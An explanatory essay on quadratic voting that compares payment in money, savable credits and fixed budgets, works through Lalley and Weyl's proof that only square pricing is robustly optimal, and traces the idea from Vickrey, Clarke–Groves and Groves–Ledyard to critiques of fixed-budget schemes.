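# Quadratic voting: how far its efficiency proofs reach

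## Quadratic voting and the two currencies it can use

Quadratic voting is a method of making group decisions in which people buy votes, and the total price rises with the square of the number they buy. One vote on a question costs one unit of some currency, two cost four, and three cost nine. Someone who cares a great deal about the question can outweigh someone who barely cares, but pays more for each additional vote. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the method for yes-or-no decisions in 2012 and has since worked on it with the statistician Steven Lalley and the law professor Eric Posner, among others.

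Advocates of quadratic voting claim that the square-cost rule is justified for collective decisions in general. Some critics accept it only when each person spreads a fixed budget over many decisions, and others doubt that it works at all. The sides disagree partly because they often have different currencies in mind. Voters might pay in money or in credits that buy only votes, and a high price means something different in each.

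Quadratic charges were proposed in both money and an artificial currency before the name "quadratic voting" existed. Lalley and Weyl (2014) recount in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that the economists Theodore Groves and John Ledyard first suggested such charges in the 1970s, as a way for a group to decide how much of a public good to provide. A public good is something like clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Groves and Ledyard meant the charges to be paid in money. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, who gave the first version of the argument that only a quadratic price works, had people divide an artificial currency among several public goods.

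### What one vote each leaves out

Suppose three people vote on a proposal. One would give 10 units of currency to see it pass, and the other two would each give 4 to stop it. A voter's *value* is how much they would give, in whatever currency is in use, to get one outcome instead of the other. The values here are +10, -4 and -4, which add up to +2. Under majority rule, the proposal fails by two votes to one.

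Passing the proposal would have been the *efficient outcome*, the one with the largest sum of voters' values. To see what this means, suppose the supporter paid each opponent 4.5 units to accept the proposal. The supporter would be 1 unit better off than when the proposal failed, and each opponent would be half a unit better off. Majority rule doesn't provide for such a deal, because a ballot records which side a voter favors but not how strongly.

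In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) imagine a town voting on a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each and that 11,000 residents would pay $2 each to avoid. Under majority rule, the opponents block the park, and the town loses out on a net gain of $978,000.

Efficiency in this sense depends on the currency, since a unit counts the same in the sum whoever holds it. If the units are dollars, a rich voter's weak preference can outweigh a poor voter's strong one. Posner and Weyl accept that the rich will pay more for a given nonfinancial good because money is worth less to them, but they think quadratic voting would still be fairer overall than majority rule.

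### The rule

Quadratic voting charges people for expressing stronger preferences. If it only asked how strongly they felt, a person who would pay $10 for the park would lose nothing by saying $100. Each voter buys votes for or against, and the side with more votes wins.

| Votes on one question | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

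The table can also be read from units to votes. Sixteen units buy four votes on a single question, two votes on each of four questions, or one vote on each of sixteen. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) describes the rule this way, with a voter's effective votes on a referendum equal to the square root of what the voter puts into it.

The price of one more vote, shown in the last column, rises roughly in proportion to the number of votes a person already has, so a voter with twice the value should, under the right conditions, stop at about twice as many votes. If the three voters above buy one vote for every ten units of value (fractions allowed), the supporter casts 1 vote, the opponents cast 0.4 each, and the proposal passes by 1 to 0.8.

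What people pay is a poor guide to how much they care. *Why does Quadratic Voting take square roots?* (2023), a page of notes on the theory, describes three voters with values of +2, -1 and -1 who cast votes in proportion to those values. The vote is a tie, as it should be, because the tally adds up votes and ignores spending. But the first voter has paid 4 units and the others 1 each, which seems odd to readers who equate strength of feeling with the amount paid.

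How many votes a person buys also depends on *marginal pivotality*, the voter's estimate of the chance that a little more voting weight will change the outcome. Posner and Weyl work through a case with thirty people in three groups of ten. Everyone in Anne's group gains $1,600 from a project, everyone in Bruce's loses $800, and everyone in Carla's loses $400. All thirty think that one more vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the outcome, so a vote is worth an expected $16 to Anne, $8 to Bruce and $4 to Carla. Each does best by buying half that number of votes, so Anne buys 8, Bruce 4 and Carla 2. The project passes by 80 votes to 60, whereas majority rule would have defeated it by 20 to 10.

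If all thirty voters instead put the chance at one in two hundred, they buy 4, 2 and 1 votes and the project still passes. But if Anne's group alone puts it at one in four hundred, its members buy 2 votes each, and the project fails by 6 to 2 although nobody's value has changed. The voters' estimate can be wrong as long as they all share it. Under this assumption, which economists call *price-taking*, every voter sees the same marginal pivotality and treats it as given, as shoppers do with a listed price.

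### What a spent unit costs the voter

The sacrifice a voter makes for a vote is only as great as the value of what they give up. Writers on quadratic voting often conflate three arrangements that need to be distinguished here.

When voters pay with money, each dollar they spend on votes is a dollar they can't spend on anything else. *Voting Squared* uses this version and has the government return the revenue in equal shares. If a town of 1,000 people spends $10,000 on votes, everyone gets $10 back, and a resident who spent $9 on three votes ends up $1 ahead whichever side wins. The refund barely lowers the price of votes, because a voter gets back only a tenth of a cent of each extra dollar they spend.

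When voters can save credits, spending one today leaves one fewer for a later decision that might matter more. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, imagine giving each voter a large stock of "voice credits" to use over a long run of referenda and elections. The value of an unspent credit for later decisions is its *continuation value*. Lalley and Weyl assume that the decisions are numerous and small enough that a voter values every credit equally, however many the voter has left (*quasi-linear preferences*). They also assume that society regards the starting allocation, such as equal shares, as fair.

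Under these assumptions, a credit behaves like a dollar, and a voter's value for an outcome is the number of credits they would give up for it. The assumptions are strong, because a voter with ten credits left before an election they care about will not value each credit as they did when they had a thousand.

Under a *fixed budget*, voters receive credits that expire after a set list of decisions, and a voter who spends a credit on one item gives up only votes on the others. Nobody has a reason to hold credits back, so everyone spends the same total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for both versions. In the money version, a voter's payoff is the value of the outcome, minus the payment, plus the refund. The fixed-budget version drops the payment and the refund and caps total spending instead.

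Casella and Sanchez ran a small version of this with four initiatives proposed for the 2016 California ballot. A participant could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, with no more than one vote on any initiative. Those weights are close to what the square-root rule gives someone dividing four credits (1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2). Anyone who cast a single heavy vote gave up their say on the other three initiatives, and there was no later ballot to save votes for.

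The two currencies differ most when there is only one decision. With money, one decision is enough, because the three voters with values of +10, -4 and -4 can each weigh votes against everything else they might buy. Expiring credits have no other use here, so if each voter gets 100, each will spend them all on ten votes, and the proposal will fail by 20 to 10, as it did under majority rule. Georgescu and colleagues note the simplest case, in which one credit and one election amount to one person, one vote. Critics who say that the method needs many decisions are therefore right about expiring credits, but this doesn't show that they are right about money.

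The economist Robin Hanson made much the same point in a 2015 Overcoming Bias post, *Trade Quarks, Not Votes*. His "quarks" are tokens that voters assemble into votes, with four quarks making a vote of size two. If voters can't save or move their quarks, they can do nothing useful with four of them except make that one vote, as everyone else does. Hanson then loosens the rules in steps, letting people save quarks for later elections, then move them between contests or trade them with one another, and finally buy them for cash. Each step adds to what a voter could have instead of that vote, and Hanson argues that it also widens the range of choices that could become more efficient.

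Actual proposals can fall between these categories. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a blog post, describes Weyl's preferred scheme as giving each voter a yearly allowance of, say, 100 credits to spend on whatever referenda come up. If unspent credits carry over, they have value in later referenda. If they expire at the end of the year, a voter who reaches the last referendum with 30 credits will spend all 30 on it, however little they care about it.

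Readers can easily take the definition of quadratic voting from one case and the proof from another. The entry *Quadratic voting* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, defines the method by an equal budget of credits, then points readers to Lalley and Weyl's 2018 article, whose argument depends on credits keeping a value for later votes. Georgescu and colleagues list that article under "no budget" and describe the original proposal as one in which voters pay real money, although the article's voters spend voice credits. The "no budget" label is mathematically reasonable, given a stock of credits too large to run out, but it is less helpful for working out which result applies to a real ballot.

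### Three views, and where the proof sits

Weyl and his co-authors hold that quadratic voting can work with either currency, a view the Big Questions post puts most bluntly: "what matters is not the currency, but the pricing scheme". Posner and Weyl wrote in 2015 that the method beats majority rule, supermajority rule and every other voting rule, at least in large groups. Lalley and Weyl extended the case to savable credits in 2018 with a theorem that, under price-taking, only a quadratic price always produces the efficient outcome. They are more careful about practice, calling high-stakes political uses "far more speculative" and advising against them without smaller experiments first.

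The view that quadratic voting suits only a fixed budget appears mostly in informal discussion of voting reform. Its supporters think the whole point is to make voters ration a limited budget over a long series of decisions, because rationing reveals their priorities. Georgescu and colleagues hold a milder view. They think fixed budgets are the most practical form of quadratic voting and attribute the slow uptake of the original money version to its lack of a spending limit, but they do not deny that it has a sound rationale.

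John Goodman and Philip Porter (2020) accept neither justification. In *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, they argue that the method is no more likely than one person, one vote to produce efficient results. They mainly dispute the assumption that all voters have the same idea of their chance of being decisive. If information is costly, they argue, organised interest groups will supply it cheaply to their own members, and beliefs about that chance will come to differ between groups. If information is free, voters can use the groups to collude. Goodman and Porter wrote about the version that uses money, so whether their criticism also applies to credits is a separate question.

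The best-known equilibrium proof is also for the money version. An equilibrium here is a set of voting strategies in which each person does best given what the others do, knowing only the odds of the others' values. In their 2014 paper, Lalley and Weyl consider a single choice between two alternatives, where each voter privately knows their own value and pays for votes in dollars. They prove that the expected inefficiency shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. In their 2018 article on voice credits, they leave the game theory to that paper and argue from price-taking instead. The proof extends to savable credits to the extent that a credit behaves like a dollar. It does not cover expiring credits, and in 2024 Georgescu and colleagues wrote that nobody had analysed the fixed-budget version rigorously, even though they expected real elections to use some form of it.

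## The argument that quadratic pricing suits any collective decision

Weyl, Lalley and Posner recommend quadratic voting for collective decisions in general. The steps in their derivation of the quadratic price are the same whatever people are deciding and whether voters pay in dollars or credits.

The argument starts with the weaknesses of the alternatives. Posner and Weyl point out that supermajority rule helps a minority only when the minority wants to keep the status quo. A minority that wants a change, such as a civil rights law, needs even more allies than it would under majority rule. Government agencies that weigh costs against benefits can in principle take into account how strongly people feel. But for things without a market price they often rely on surveys, and respondents lose nothing by giving an inflated or careless answer.

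### Why a flat price fails

Selling votes at a fixed price, say $1 each, would make people pay to exaggerate, as markets do, but it can let a project pass even when its total losses exceed its gains. Posner and Weyl illustrate the problem with two people, Pro and Con. Pro would gain $1,000 from a project and Con would lose $50. Each thinks that one more vote shifts the chance of approval by one percentage point. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro, who buys many, and 50 cents to Con, who buys none. Twenty-one people like Con would lose $1,050 in total, more than Pro would gain, but none of them would buy a vote and the project would still pass.

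The flat price is the problem here because people who value a vote at less than a dollar buy none. For the vote to produce the right result, Con has to buy exactly one-twentieth as many votes as Pro.

### The derivation

When v votes cost v², a voter who already holds v votes pays for a little more voting weight at a rate of 2v per vote. Lalley and Weyl write a voter's value as 2u, so that u is half the value, positive for supporters and negative for opponents. They write p for marginal pivotality. Buying v votes brings an expected gain of 2puv, and the voter chooses v to make

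2puv − v²

as large as possible. Each further vote adds 2pu to the gain and 2v to the cost, so the voter stops where the two are equal, at v = pu.

If everyone has the same p, the vote total is p times the sum of everyone's values u. Since p is positive, the total is positive exactly when that sum is positive, so the efficient outcome wins. The organizer doesn't need to know p or anybody's value, and voters need only consider their own interests.

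With p at one percent, Pro now buys 5 votes and each Con buys a quarter of a vote. The twenty-one Cons cast 5.25 votes and defeat the project, as they should. This works only if the rule allows fractional votes. If voters could buy only whole votes, each Con would have to pay $1 for something worth 50 cents and would drop out again. The version in The Big Questions post sells a tenth of a vote for a penny.

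Multiplying the whole price list by a constant makes no difference to the result. At 10v², everyone buys a tenth as many votes and pays a tenth as much, and the same side wins. (The post says a hundredth as many votes and no change in payments, which is a slip.)

### Why only the square works

The derivation shows that a square price works, but not that other prices fail. Lalley and Weyl's 2018 theorem covers smooth pricing rules that charge the same for votes on either side and whose marginal price rises as a voter buys more. They call such a rule *robustly optimal* if, for every positive p, every number of voters and every list of values, price-taking voters produce a vote total with the same sign as the sum of their values. They proved that a rule is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic, meaning that v votes cost some positive constant times v².

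This standard is demanding because a single list of values that produces the wrong result rules out a pricing scheme. Majority rule fails it, even though it gives the efficient outcome whenever the larger group also has more at stake, which may be most of the time.

Varying the exponent in the price illustrates the theorem. If v votes cost v^a, for any a above 1, the voter stops buying where 2pu = av^(a − 1), so the number of votes is proportional to u^(1/(a − 1)). When a is 2, votes are proportional to values. When a is 3, they are proportional to the square root of the value, so someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. When a is 1.5, they are proportional to the square of the value, and the same person buys sixteen times as many.

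If p is 0.1, the supporter with a value of +10 buys 0.5 votes under the square price and the two opponents at -4 buy 0.2 each, so the proposal passes by 0.5 to 0.4. Everyone buys half as many votes as in the earlier version of this example, so the proportions are the same. Under the cubic price, the supporter buys 0.58 votes and each opponent buys 0.37, so the proposal fails despite its net value of +2. If the opponents' values are -6 each instead, the net value is -2. The proposal then fails under the square price but passes under a price with a = 1.5.

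| Cost of v votes | +10 against -4 and -4 (should pass) | +10 against -6 and -6 (should fail) |
|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | 0.44 to 0.14, passes | 0.44 to 0.32, passes |
| v squared | 0.50 to 0.40, passes | 0.50 to 0.60, fails |
| v cubed | 0.58 to 0.73, fails | 0.58 to 0.89, fails |

Each of the other two prices gives the right result in one column. The gentler price favors the person who cares most, and the steeper price favors the side with more people.

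As a falls towards 1, small differences in value produce very large differences in votes. At a = 1.1, one voter at +10 casts 0.39 votes and beats two voters at -9, who cast 0.27 between them. The voter with the most intense preference becomes a dictator as a gets closer still to 1. As a grows very large, everyone buys about one vote regardless of value, which is majority rule. Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as the best point between these two extremes.

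The proof in *An Online Appendix to "Quadratic Voting"* (Lalley and Weyl, 2017) extends this to every other pricing rule. If a rule isn't quadratic, there must be two voters who don't buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Lalley and Weyl build an electorate from copies of these two, with the stronger preference on one side and the weaker on the other. They choose the size of each group so that total value slightly favors one side while total votes favor the other.

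For example, suppose one supporter at +4 faces three opponents at -1 under the cubic price. The proposal should pass, but the supporter buys only twice as many votes as each opponent and loses by 2 to 3. With a = 1.5, the same supporter would beat five opponents at -1 by 16 to 5, though the proposal should fail.

### From Vickrey's auction to Weyl's votes

*Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces quadratic voting back through half a century of work on the principle that people act efficiently when each bears the cost their actions impose on everyone else.

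William Vickrey applied it to auctions in 1961. In his sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who goes without it. A bidder's own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, so they can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them.

Edward Clarke applied the idea to public decisions in 1971, and Theodore Groves generalized it. Economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Everyone announces a value, and the side with the larger total wins. A person pays only if their announcement changed the outcome, and they pay the margin by which the other side would have won without them.

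If the supporter announces 10 and the two opponents announce 4 each, the proposal passes. Without the supporter, the opponents would have won by 8, so the supporter pays 8. The opponents pay nothing, because the proposal would have passed without either of them. An opponent who wanted to block it alone would have to announce more than 6, and would then pay 6 to avoid a loss of 4. Even in a group of three, each voter does best by announcing their true value, whatever the others announce. Quadratic voting lacks this property because its voters have to estimate p.

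But suppose that the two opponents agree to announce 11 each. The proposal now loses by 12, and it would still lose by 1 if either of them stayed away. Neither changes the outcome alone, so neither pays anything. Two people on the same side can do this in an electorate of any size if they announce large enough figures. Under quadratic voting, people pay for every vote they cast, whether or not it is decisive.

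The payments under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves are a second difficulty. In the honest version of the example, the supporter pays 8 for an outcome worth 10, compared with 0.25 under quadratic voting with p at 0.1. In a large electorate, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charges almost nobody, but the rare person who tips the result may owe anything up to the full value they announced. Lalley and Weyl conclude that these large, uncertain payments tie the mechanism to real money, which may be unjust where wealth is unequal. Under quadratic voting, people know their payment in advance, so a limited stock of credits can replace money.

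The mechanism also collects money that the organizer can't simply return to the voters. If voters shared it, they would have a reason to change their announcements to raise other people's charges.

In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, the economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet replaced the uncertain charge with its expected amount, which allows the organizer to return the money. For a yes-or-no decision, this expected charge is roughly proportional to the square of the value a person announces. Someone who announces x changes the result only if the other side would otherwise have won by less than x, and in a large group the chance of that is roughly proportional to x. When it happens, the others lose between 0 and x, or about half of x on average. Multiplying the chance by the average loss gives an amount proportional to x squared.

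To set this charge, however, the organizer has to know how likely voters think a close result is. Quadratic voting avoids this requirement by charging the square of the number of votes bought and letting people scale their purchases up or down, so that they reveal a number proportional to their value instead of the value itself.

Groves and John Ledyard had already arrived at their quadratic charge for public goods in a different way. *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1977) presents a scheme in which people tell the government how much to add to, or subtract from, everyone else's requests. Each person pays a fixed share of the cost, plus a charge that grows with the square of the gap between their request and the average of the others'. A further adjustment, which a person's own request can't affect, balances the budget.

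The gaps cancel out across the group, so the extra taxes that people would each owe for requesting one more unit add up to exactly what the unit costs. People stop asking for more when their extra tax equals what another unit is worth to them, so the group stops where the total worth of another unit equals its cost.

Groves and Ledyard thought the scheme would be impractical to use directly, since each person's best request depends on everyone else's. They report that Vernon Smith had devised a way for people to adjust their requests step by step, and that the small groups in his experiments quickly reached the best amount.

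Hylland and Zeckhauser's artificial-currency scheme decides how much of something to provide, whereas voters usually choose between yes and no. Weyl adapted the square price to yes-or-no votes in a paper he first circulated in 2012, and he credited their scheme as part of his inspiration. In the April 2013 version, *Quadratic Vote Buying* (Weyl, 2013), voters pay in money and each person's payment goes to the others. Weyl grants that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is better in some ways, since it is exactly efficient in groups of any size and requires no guesswork. But he considers it unworkable because of collusion and the money left over.

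That draft opens with a warning that many of its results are conjectures and many proofs are missing. It also makes a weaker claim for the square price than the later theorem does. In a large electorate people buy so few votes that only the price of the first small fraction of a vote matters, so any price that is close to quadratic near zero should work. The 2018 theorem singles out the exact square because it requires the right result at every p and for every number of voters, including cases in which people buy many votes.

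Weyl also considered using the refunds to narrow gaps in wealth, a goal separate from efficiency. In his calculations, a price with an exponent a between about 1.5 and 1.7 did this best, though the square came close.

### What the theorem takes as given

Each part of 2puv − v² rests on an assumption. One is that all voters share the same p. The economists Dennis Mueller and Charles Laine proposed this assumption in the 1970s, and the example of Anne's group showed that the wrong side can win without it. Lalley and Weyl call it "a useful heuristic" and don't expect it to hold exactly among strategic voters. The separate equilibrium proof deals with how closely it holds.

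Subtracting v² assumes that each credit spent is a loss, and the same loss however many credits the voter has left. Each unspent credit must therefore have the same positive value to the voter after the vote. Credits that expire after the vote have no such value, so there is nothing to subtract and the derivation of v = pu fails. The Big Questions post sets a similar condition for money, that payments must be too small to leave anyone feeling substantially poorer. Its claim that the currency doesn't matter is true only when a condition of this kind holds.

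The remaining variable, u, measures a voter's stake in units of the currency. Adding these stakes across voters is legitimate only if we assume that the starting distribution of credits is fair.

If the two opponents had received more credits than the supporter, so that each credit was worth half as much to them, their values in credits would double from -4 to -8 and the proposal would fail. That result would also be optimal under the theorem. The theorem therefore can't help anyone decide whether equal shares of credits are fair, or whether dollars are a fair currency when some people have far more of them.

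Within these limits the argument is as general as its advocates say, at least for decisions between two options. Lalley and Weyl are much more cautious about where to use quadratic pricing. They point to polling and survey research, where they report that early studies found significant improvements over existing ways of measuring preferences. They warn about high-stakes uses in corporate governance as well as politics, though they want the smaller trials to become more ambitious over time. Another reason to start small is that they assume each decision is minor, which is reasonable for a street light but not for a presidential election.

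## The argument that it suits only a fixed budget spread over many decisions

When credits buy only votes and then expire, a voter who spends them gives up only influence over other decisions. People who favor fixed budgets conclude that a ballot can measure how much voters care if it has thirty questions, but not if it has one.

Tideman and Plassmann agree that points have an opportunity cost only if the group makes several decisions together. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong went further and wrote of quadratic voting in general, "It's absolutely not meant to decide one decision." The commenter thought the rule works by making people divide a limited supply of tokens over a long period, which shows what they really value.

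Abram Demski, who had started the discussion, asked how this showed that the results would be even approximately right. As he understood Weyl's argument, the vote total is a good guide because each person's votes are roughly proportional to what that person stands to gain. He also rejected the commenter's suggestion that voters should plan their spending around each option's chance of winning. He replied that spending should vary with how much the issue matters, and that a vote that also depends on the odds is a distorted measure of what people want. The commenter admitted having no good answer.

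Demski's question matters because a vote has to compare different people's concerns, and rationing makes each person compare only their own.

### How a voter divides the budget

Suppose a ballot lists several yes-or-no decisions and each voter gets B credits. As in the earlier derivation, v(k), p(k) and u(k) are the voter's votes, marginal pivotality and half-value for decision k.

The votes on decision k bring an expected gain of 2p(k)u(k)v(k). The 2 appears in every term, so it has no effect on the best way to divide the credits. The voter therefore makes

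p(1)u(1)v(1) + p(2)u(2)v(2) + …

as large as possible, subject to the squared votes v(1)² + v(2)² + … adding up to B, with no cost to subtract.

A little more voting weight on decision k adds p(k)u(k) per vote and uses up 2v(k) credits per vote. If a credit did more good on one decision than on another, the voter would move it. At the best division, a credit does equal good everywhere, which means that votes are proportional to p(k)u(k). The voter then scales all the votes up until the budget runs out:

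v(k) = √B × p(k)u(k) / √(p(1)²u(1)² + p(2)²u(2)² + …)

A voter with 100 credits faces two equally close decisions and values them at 30 and 40. The square root of 30² + 40² is 50, and the square root of the budget is 10, so the voter casts 10 × 30/50 = 6 votes on the first decision and 10 × 40/50 = 8 on the second. These votes use 36 and 64 credits, which is the whole budget. Halving both values would leave the votes unchanged.

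The square matters as much here as in the money version, because only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to the voter's values. If v votes cost v credits, this voter would put all 100 credits on the second decision, because each vote there is worth 40 and each vote on the first is worth 30. Under a cubic price, the ratio of votes would be about 1.15 to 1, while the ratio of values is 1.33 to 1.

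If people can buy fractions of a vote, the size of the budget doesn't matter, because giving everyone four times as many credits just doubles everyone's votes. It matters a good deal if they can buy only whole votes. With 4 credits, the same voter can then cast one vote on each decision, worth 70 in total, or two votes on the second, worth 80, and so does better to ignore the first.

With a single decision, p and u cancel out of the formula, so everyone with a preference casts √B votes. This is why the three voters with 100 credits each ended up with majority rule.

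### What a second decision adds

The three voters with values of +10, -4 and -4 can show a fixed budget at its best if their ballot includes a second proposal. The supporter of the first proposal mildly dislikes the second, with a value of -1, and the two opponents strongly favor it, with values of +8 each.

Each opponent now casts 4.47 votes against the first proposal and 8.94 for the second. The supporter casts 9.95 votes for the first proposal and about 1 against the second. Both proposals pass, and both should, since the second has a net value of +15. The opponents cast fewer votes against the first proposal because they cared more about the second, and no money changed hands.

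But the first proposal passed only because of how the opponents felt about the second.

| Each opponent's value for the second proposal | Votes each opponent casts against the first | Result for the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | fails, 9.95 to 20 |
| +3 | 8 | fails, 9.95 to 16 |
| +8 | 4.47 | passes, 9.95 to 8.94 |
| +16 | 2.43 | passes, 9.95 to 4.85 |

In every row the first proposal is worth +10 to one person and -4 to each of the others, so the efficient outcome is always the same. The vote reaches that outcome only when the opponents value the second proposal at about 7 or more. In the money version, under price-taking, the second proposal would not affect the vote on the first.

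### Two voters who cancel out

If the voter with values of 30 and 40 faces one with values of -3 and -4, both decisions end in a tie, although the first voter cares ten times as much about each. Their values are in the same ratio and both spend all 100 credits, so the second voter's votes of -6 and -8 cancel the first voter's 6 and 8. Majority rule would also produce two ties. In the money version, the first voter would buy ten times as many votes on each decision and win both.

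The reason is that a credit is worth ten times as much to the first voter as to the second, and credits can't be bought or sold. In the money version, a dollar is worth the same to both voters, so the difference in their votes reflects the difference in how much they value the outcome.

Someone who favors fixed budgets could say that a tie is the right answer. The values of 30 and 40 might be in dollars, and the first voter might be rich. Georgescu and colleagues count removing the influence of personal wealth as an advantage of the fixed budget. But the first voter might instead be someone whose house stands in the way of both projects, and the formula gives the same two ballots in either case. Equal budgets give each person the same total say. That is a defensible idea of fairness, but it is different from weighing what people stand to gain and lose.

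Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017) explain in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* why no procedure can be sure of finding the outcome with the greatest total benefit if voters report only which available option they like best and nothing ties one voter's scale of preferences to another's. A voter whose values were all multiplied by ten would still give the same answers. A fixed-budget ballot is an answer of this kind, because it shows the ratio between a voter's values, such as 30 to 40, but not their size.

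### When many decisions even this out

The differences between voters shrink if everyone's concerns average out to about the same strength. Suppose each voter has a value of either 1 or 10 on each decision, for or against, with equal odds and independently of the other decisions. Suppose also that all the decisions are equally close.

With one decision, the scaling factor in the formula is ten times larger for the person with a value of 1 than for the person with a value of 10, so both cast the same number of votes. With 25 decisions, nearly everyone has a mix of strong and weak concerns, and the scaling factors typically differ from their average by about 10 percent. With 100 decisions, the figure is about 5 percent. Votes are then nearly proportional to values, both across voters and within each ballot, and the efficient outcome wins unless the decision is close.

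This is the best argument for a long list, but it depends on the list covering unrelated subjects. Suppose instead that a town votes on ten proposals about its schools. Three parents value every proposal at +5, so each casts 3.16 votes on each. A neighbor without children values the first proposal at -1 and has no opinion about the other nine. With no other use for the credits, the neighbor spends all 100 to cast 10 votes against the first proposal, which fails by 9.49 votes to 10 even though its net value is +14.

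Adding more school questions makes this worse, because the parents have to spread their credits more thinly and the neighbor doesn't. Adding questions about roads and taxes would help if the neighbor cares about those. Whoever writes the list therefore has some power over the result, even without adding bills to drain the other side's credits. More questions won't help if one person has more at stake than others in nearly everything the town decides, because that person's concerns never average out to the same strength as everyone else's.

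### How close each decision looks

Demski also objected that votes in the formula depend on the odds, p(k), as well as on u(k), so people spend less on decisions that look settled.

If all voters agree on how close each decision is, p(k) multiplies every vote on decision k, for and against, by the same amount. If everyone thinks a road proposal is half as close as a park proposal, both sides cast half as many votes on the road as they otherwise would. As in the money version, this alone can't turn a winning total into a losing one.

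The odds also appear in the square root in the formula's denominator, which differs for each voter. In the three-voter case where both proposals passed, suppose everyone now thinks the second proposal is almost certain to pass, so that a vote on it is only a quarter as likely to matter as a vote on the first. The opponents move credits to the first proposal, and each casts 8.94 votes against it. Its supporter was already spending nearly all their credits on it and can add almost nothing. The first proposal now fails, with 10 votes for and 17.9 against.

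Nobody's values changed, and everybody agreed about the odds. The same reversal happens if the second proposal stays as close as before and the first becomes four times closer, because only the ratio matters. Demski was therefore right that the odds distort the vote, though for yes-or-no decisions the harm comes through the budget that links one decision to another. (He was mainly worried about choices among several candidates, where people may abandon a good candidate because they expect everyone else to.)

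### Hylland and Zeckhauser's public goods

Hylland and Zeckhauser worked out a fixed-budget scheme in detail some thirty years before Weyl's first paper on vote buying. As Tideman and Plassmann describe it, the scheme, first circulated in 1979, goes like this:

1. The government proposes an amount of each public good and gives every citizen the same number of "influence points."
2. Each citizen divides the points among the goods, and says for each one whether they want more or less of it.
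3. The government converts points into changes by taking square roots. A citizen who spends 9 points on having more parks raises the amount of parks by 3 units, and one who spends 9 points on having less lowers it by 3.
4. The government adds up all the changes and announces a revised proposal. Everyone gets to respond again, until the requests for each good cancel out.

Suppose the city proposes $100,000 for parks and $100,000 for libraries, a unit is $1,000, and each of three citizens has 25 points. The first asks for 3 more units for parks and 4 more for libraries, which uses 9 + 16 points. The second asks for 4 more for parks and 3 fewer for libraries. The third uses all 25 points to ask for 5 fewer units for parks. The requests add up to 2 more units for parks and 1 more for libraries, so the next proposal is $102,000 and $101,000. The citizens' requests change with the amounts. Someone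 who wanted more for parks at $100,000 may be content at $110,000 and shift their points to libraries.

In each round, a citizen does best by asking for changes in proportion to what one more unit of each good is worth to them. This is the same result as v(k) in proportion to p(k)u(k), but without p(k), because every point spent moves the amount a little, whereas a vote on a yes-or-no question matters only if it tips the result. This removes the distortion from the odds of tipping the result, but requires asking everyone repeatedly.

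When requests for more and less of a public good cancel out, the gains from a small increase to those who want more equal the losses to those who want less, measured in points. The economist Paul Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good requires them to be equal in dollars, after counting the cost of producing the good. Tideman and Plassmann note that the two conditions generally agree only if a point is worth the same number of dollars to every citizen, and that no government could know enough to ensure this.

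On this argument, the scheme is attractive when all goods are public and the group produces them from resources it already has. When there are also private goods, a citizen who cares little about parks or libraries would gladly sell points to a neighbor who cares a lot, and both would be better off. Forbidding the sale loses that gain, except by luck, while allowing it lets people use wealth to buy influence again.

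### Whether anyone has proved that it works

All of this assumes that people ask in each round for what they want at that moment. But a citizen who expects later rounds to raise library spending anyway could put all their points on parks now. Posner and Weyl acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had proved anything about the efficiency of Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme when people act strategically, don't know each other's preferences, and have to reach the result by repeated adjustment. They noted that in small groups, strategic play can lead to an outcome that could be improved for everyone. They conjectured that this problem fades in large groups, as a similar one does in markets.

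They said much the same about lists of yes-or-no decisions paid for with credits. Nobody knew whether the efficiency result for money carried over. If it did, they added, it could hold only in a narrower sense, since voters can use credits to trade off decisions on the list against each other, but not against anything outside it. A proof also couldn't simply assume that all voters see the same p(k), because Lalley and Weyl found this assumption to be false in equilibrium even for one decision paid for in money.

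Later work has dealt with parts of the problem. Garg and colleagues studied a procedure much like Hylland and Zeckhauser's in which randomly chosen voters take turns. Each moves the current proposal to the point they like best within a certain distance, which shrinks each turn. A limit on straight-line distance is the same as a quadratic budget, because it caps the sum of the squared changes.

Garg and colleagues proved that this procedure settles on the outcome with the greatest total benefit if each voter's loss is the straight-line distance from their ideal outcome to the actual one. Voters with such preferences all feel a small step in their ideal direction equally strongly, so giving them equal budgets doesn't reduce the total benefit. For most other preferences, the paper left open whether the process settles at all. Answering honestly is the best strategy only for a voter who takes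 the last turn and isn't near the edge of what the rules allow. The paper gives simple examples of earlier voters gaining by answering dishonestly. Garg and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible in a large population but didn't prove it.

Garg and colleagues also tried the procedure on more than 2,000 workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk, who adjusted US federal spending on defense, healthcare, and a combined category for transportation, science and education, along with income tax. Three separate groups used the quadratic limit, each working from two different starting budgets. Each group reached the same final budget from both starting points, but the three groups ended up at two different budgets. A rule that capped the change to each item separately produced the same budget in all six runs. Garg and colleagues considered whether the quadratic groups had run out of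 turns and concluded that they had settled on different budgets. If so, the result of a quadratic procedure may depend on who takes part and in what order, which is a practical problem even when everyone is sincere.

Georgescu and colleagues are more optimistic about credits, which they consider for a single election with several options. They argue that in the money version each person pays less as the population grows, so in a large enough society everyone can take part on any budget, however small. They conclude that the results for money also hold for a fixed budget. They don't prove this, and the conclusion has a problem in the simplest case, an election with two options.

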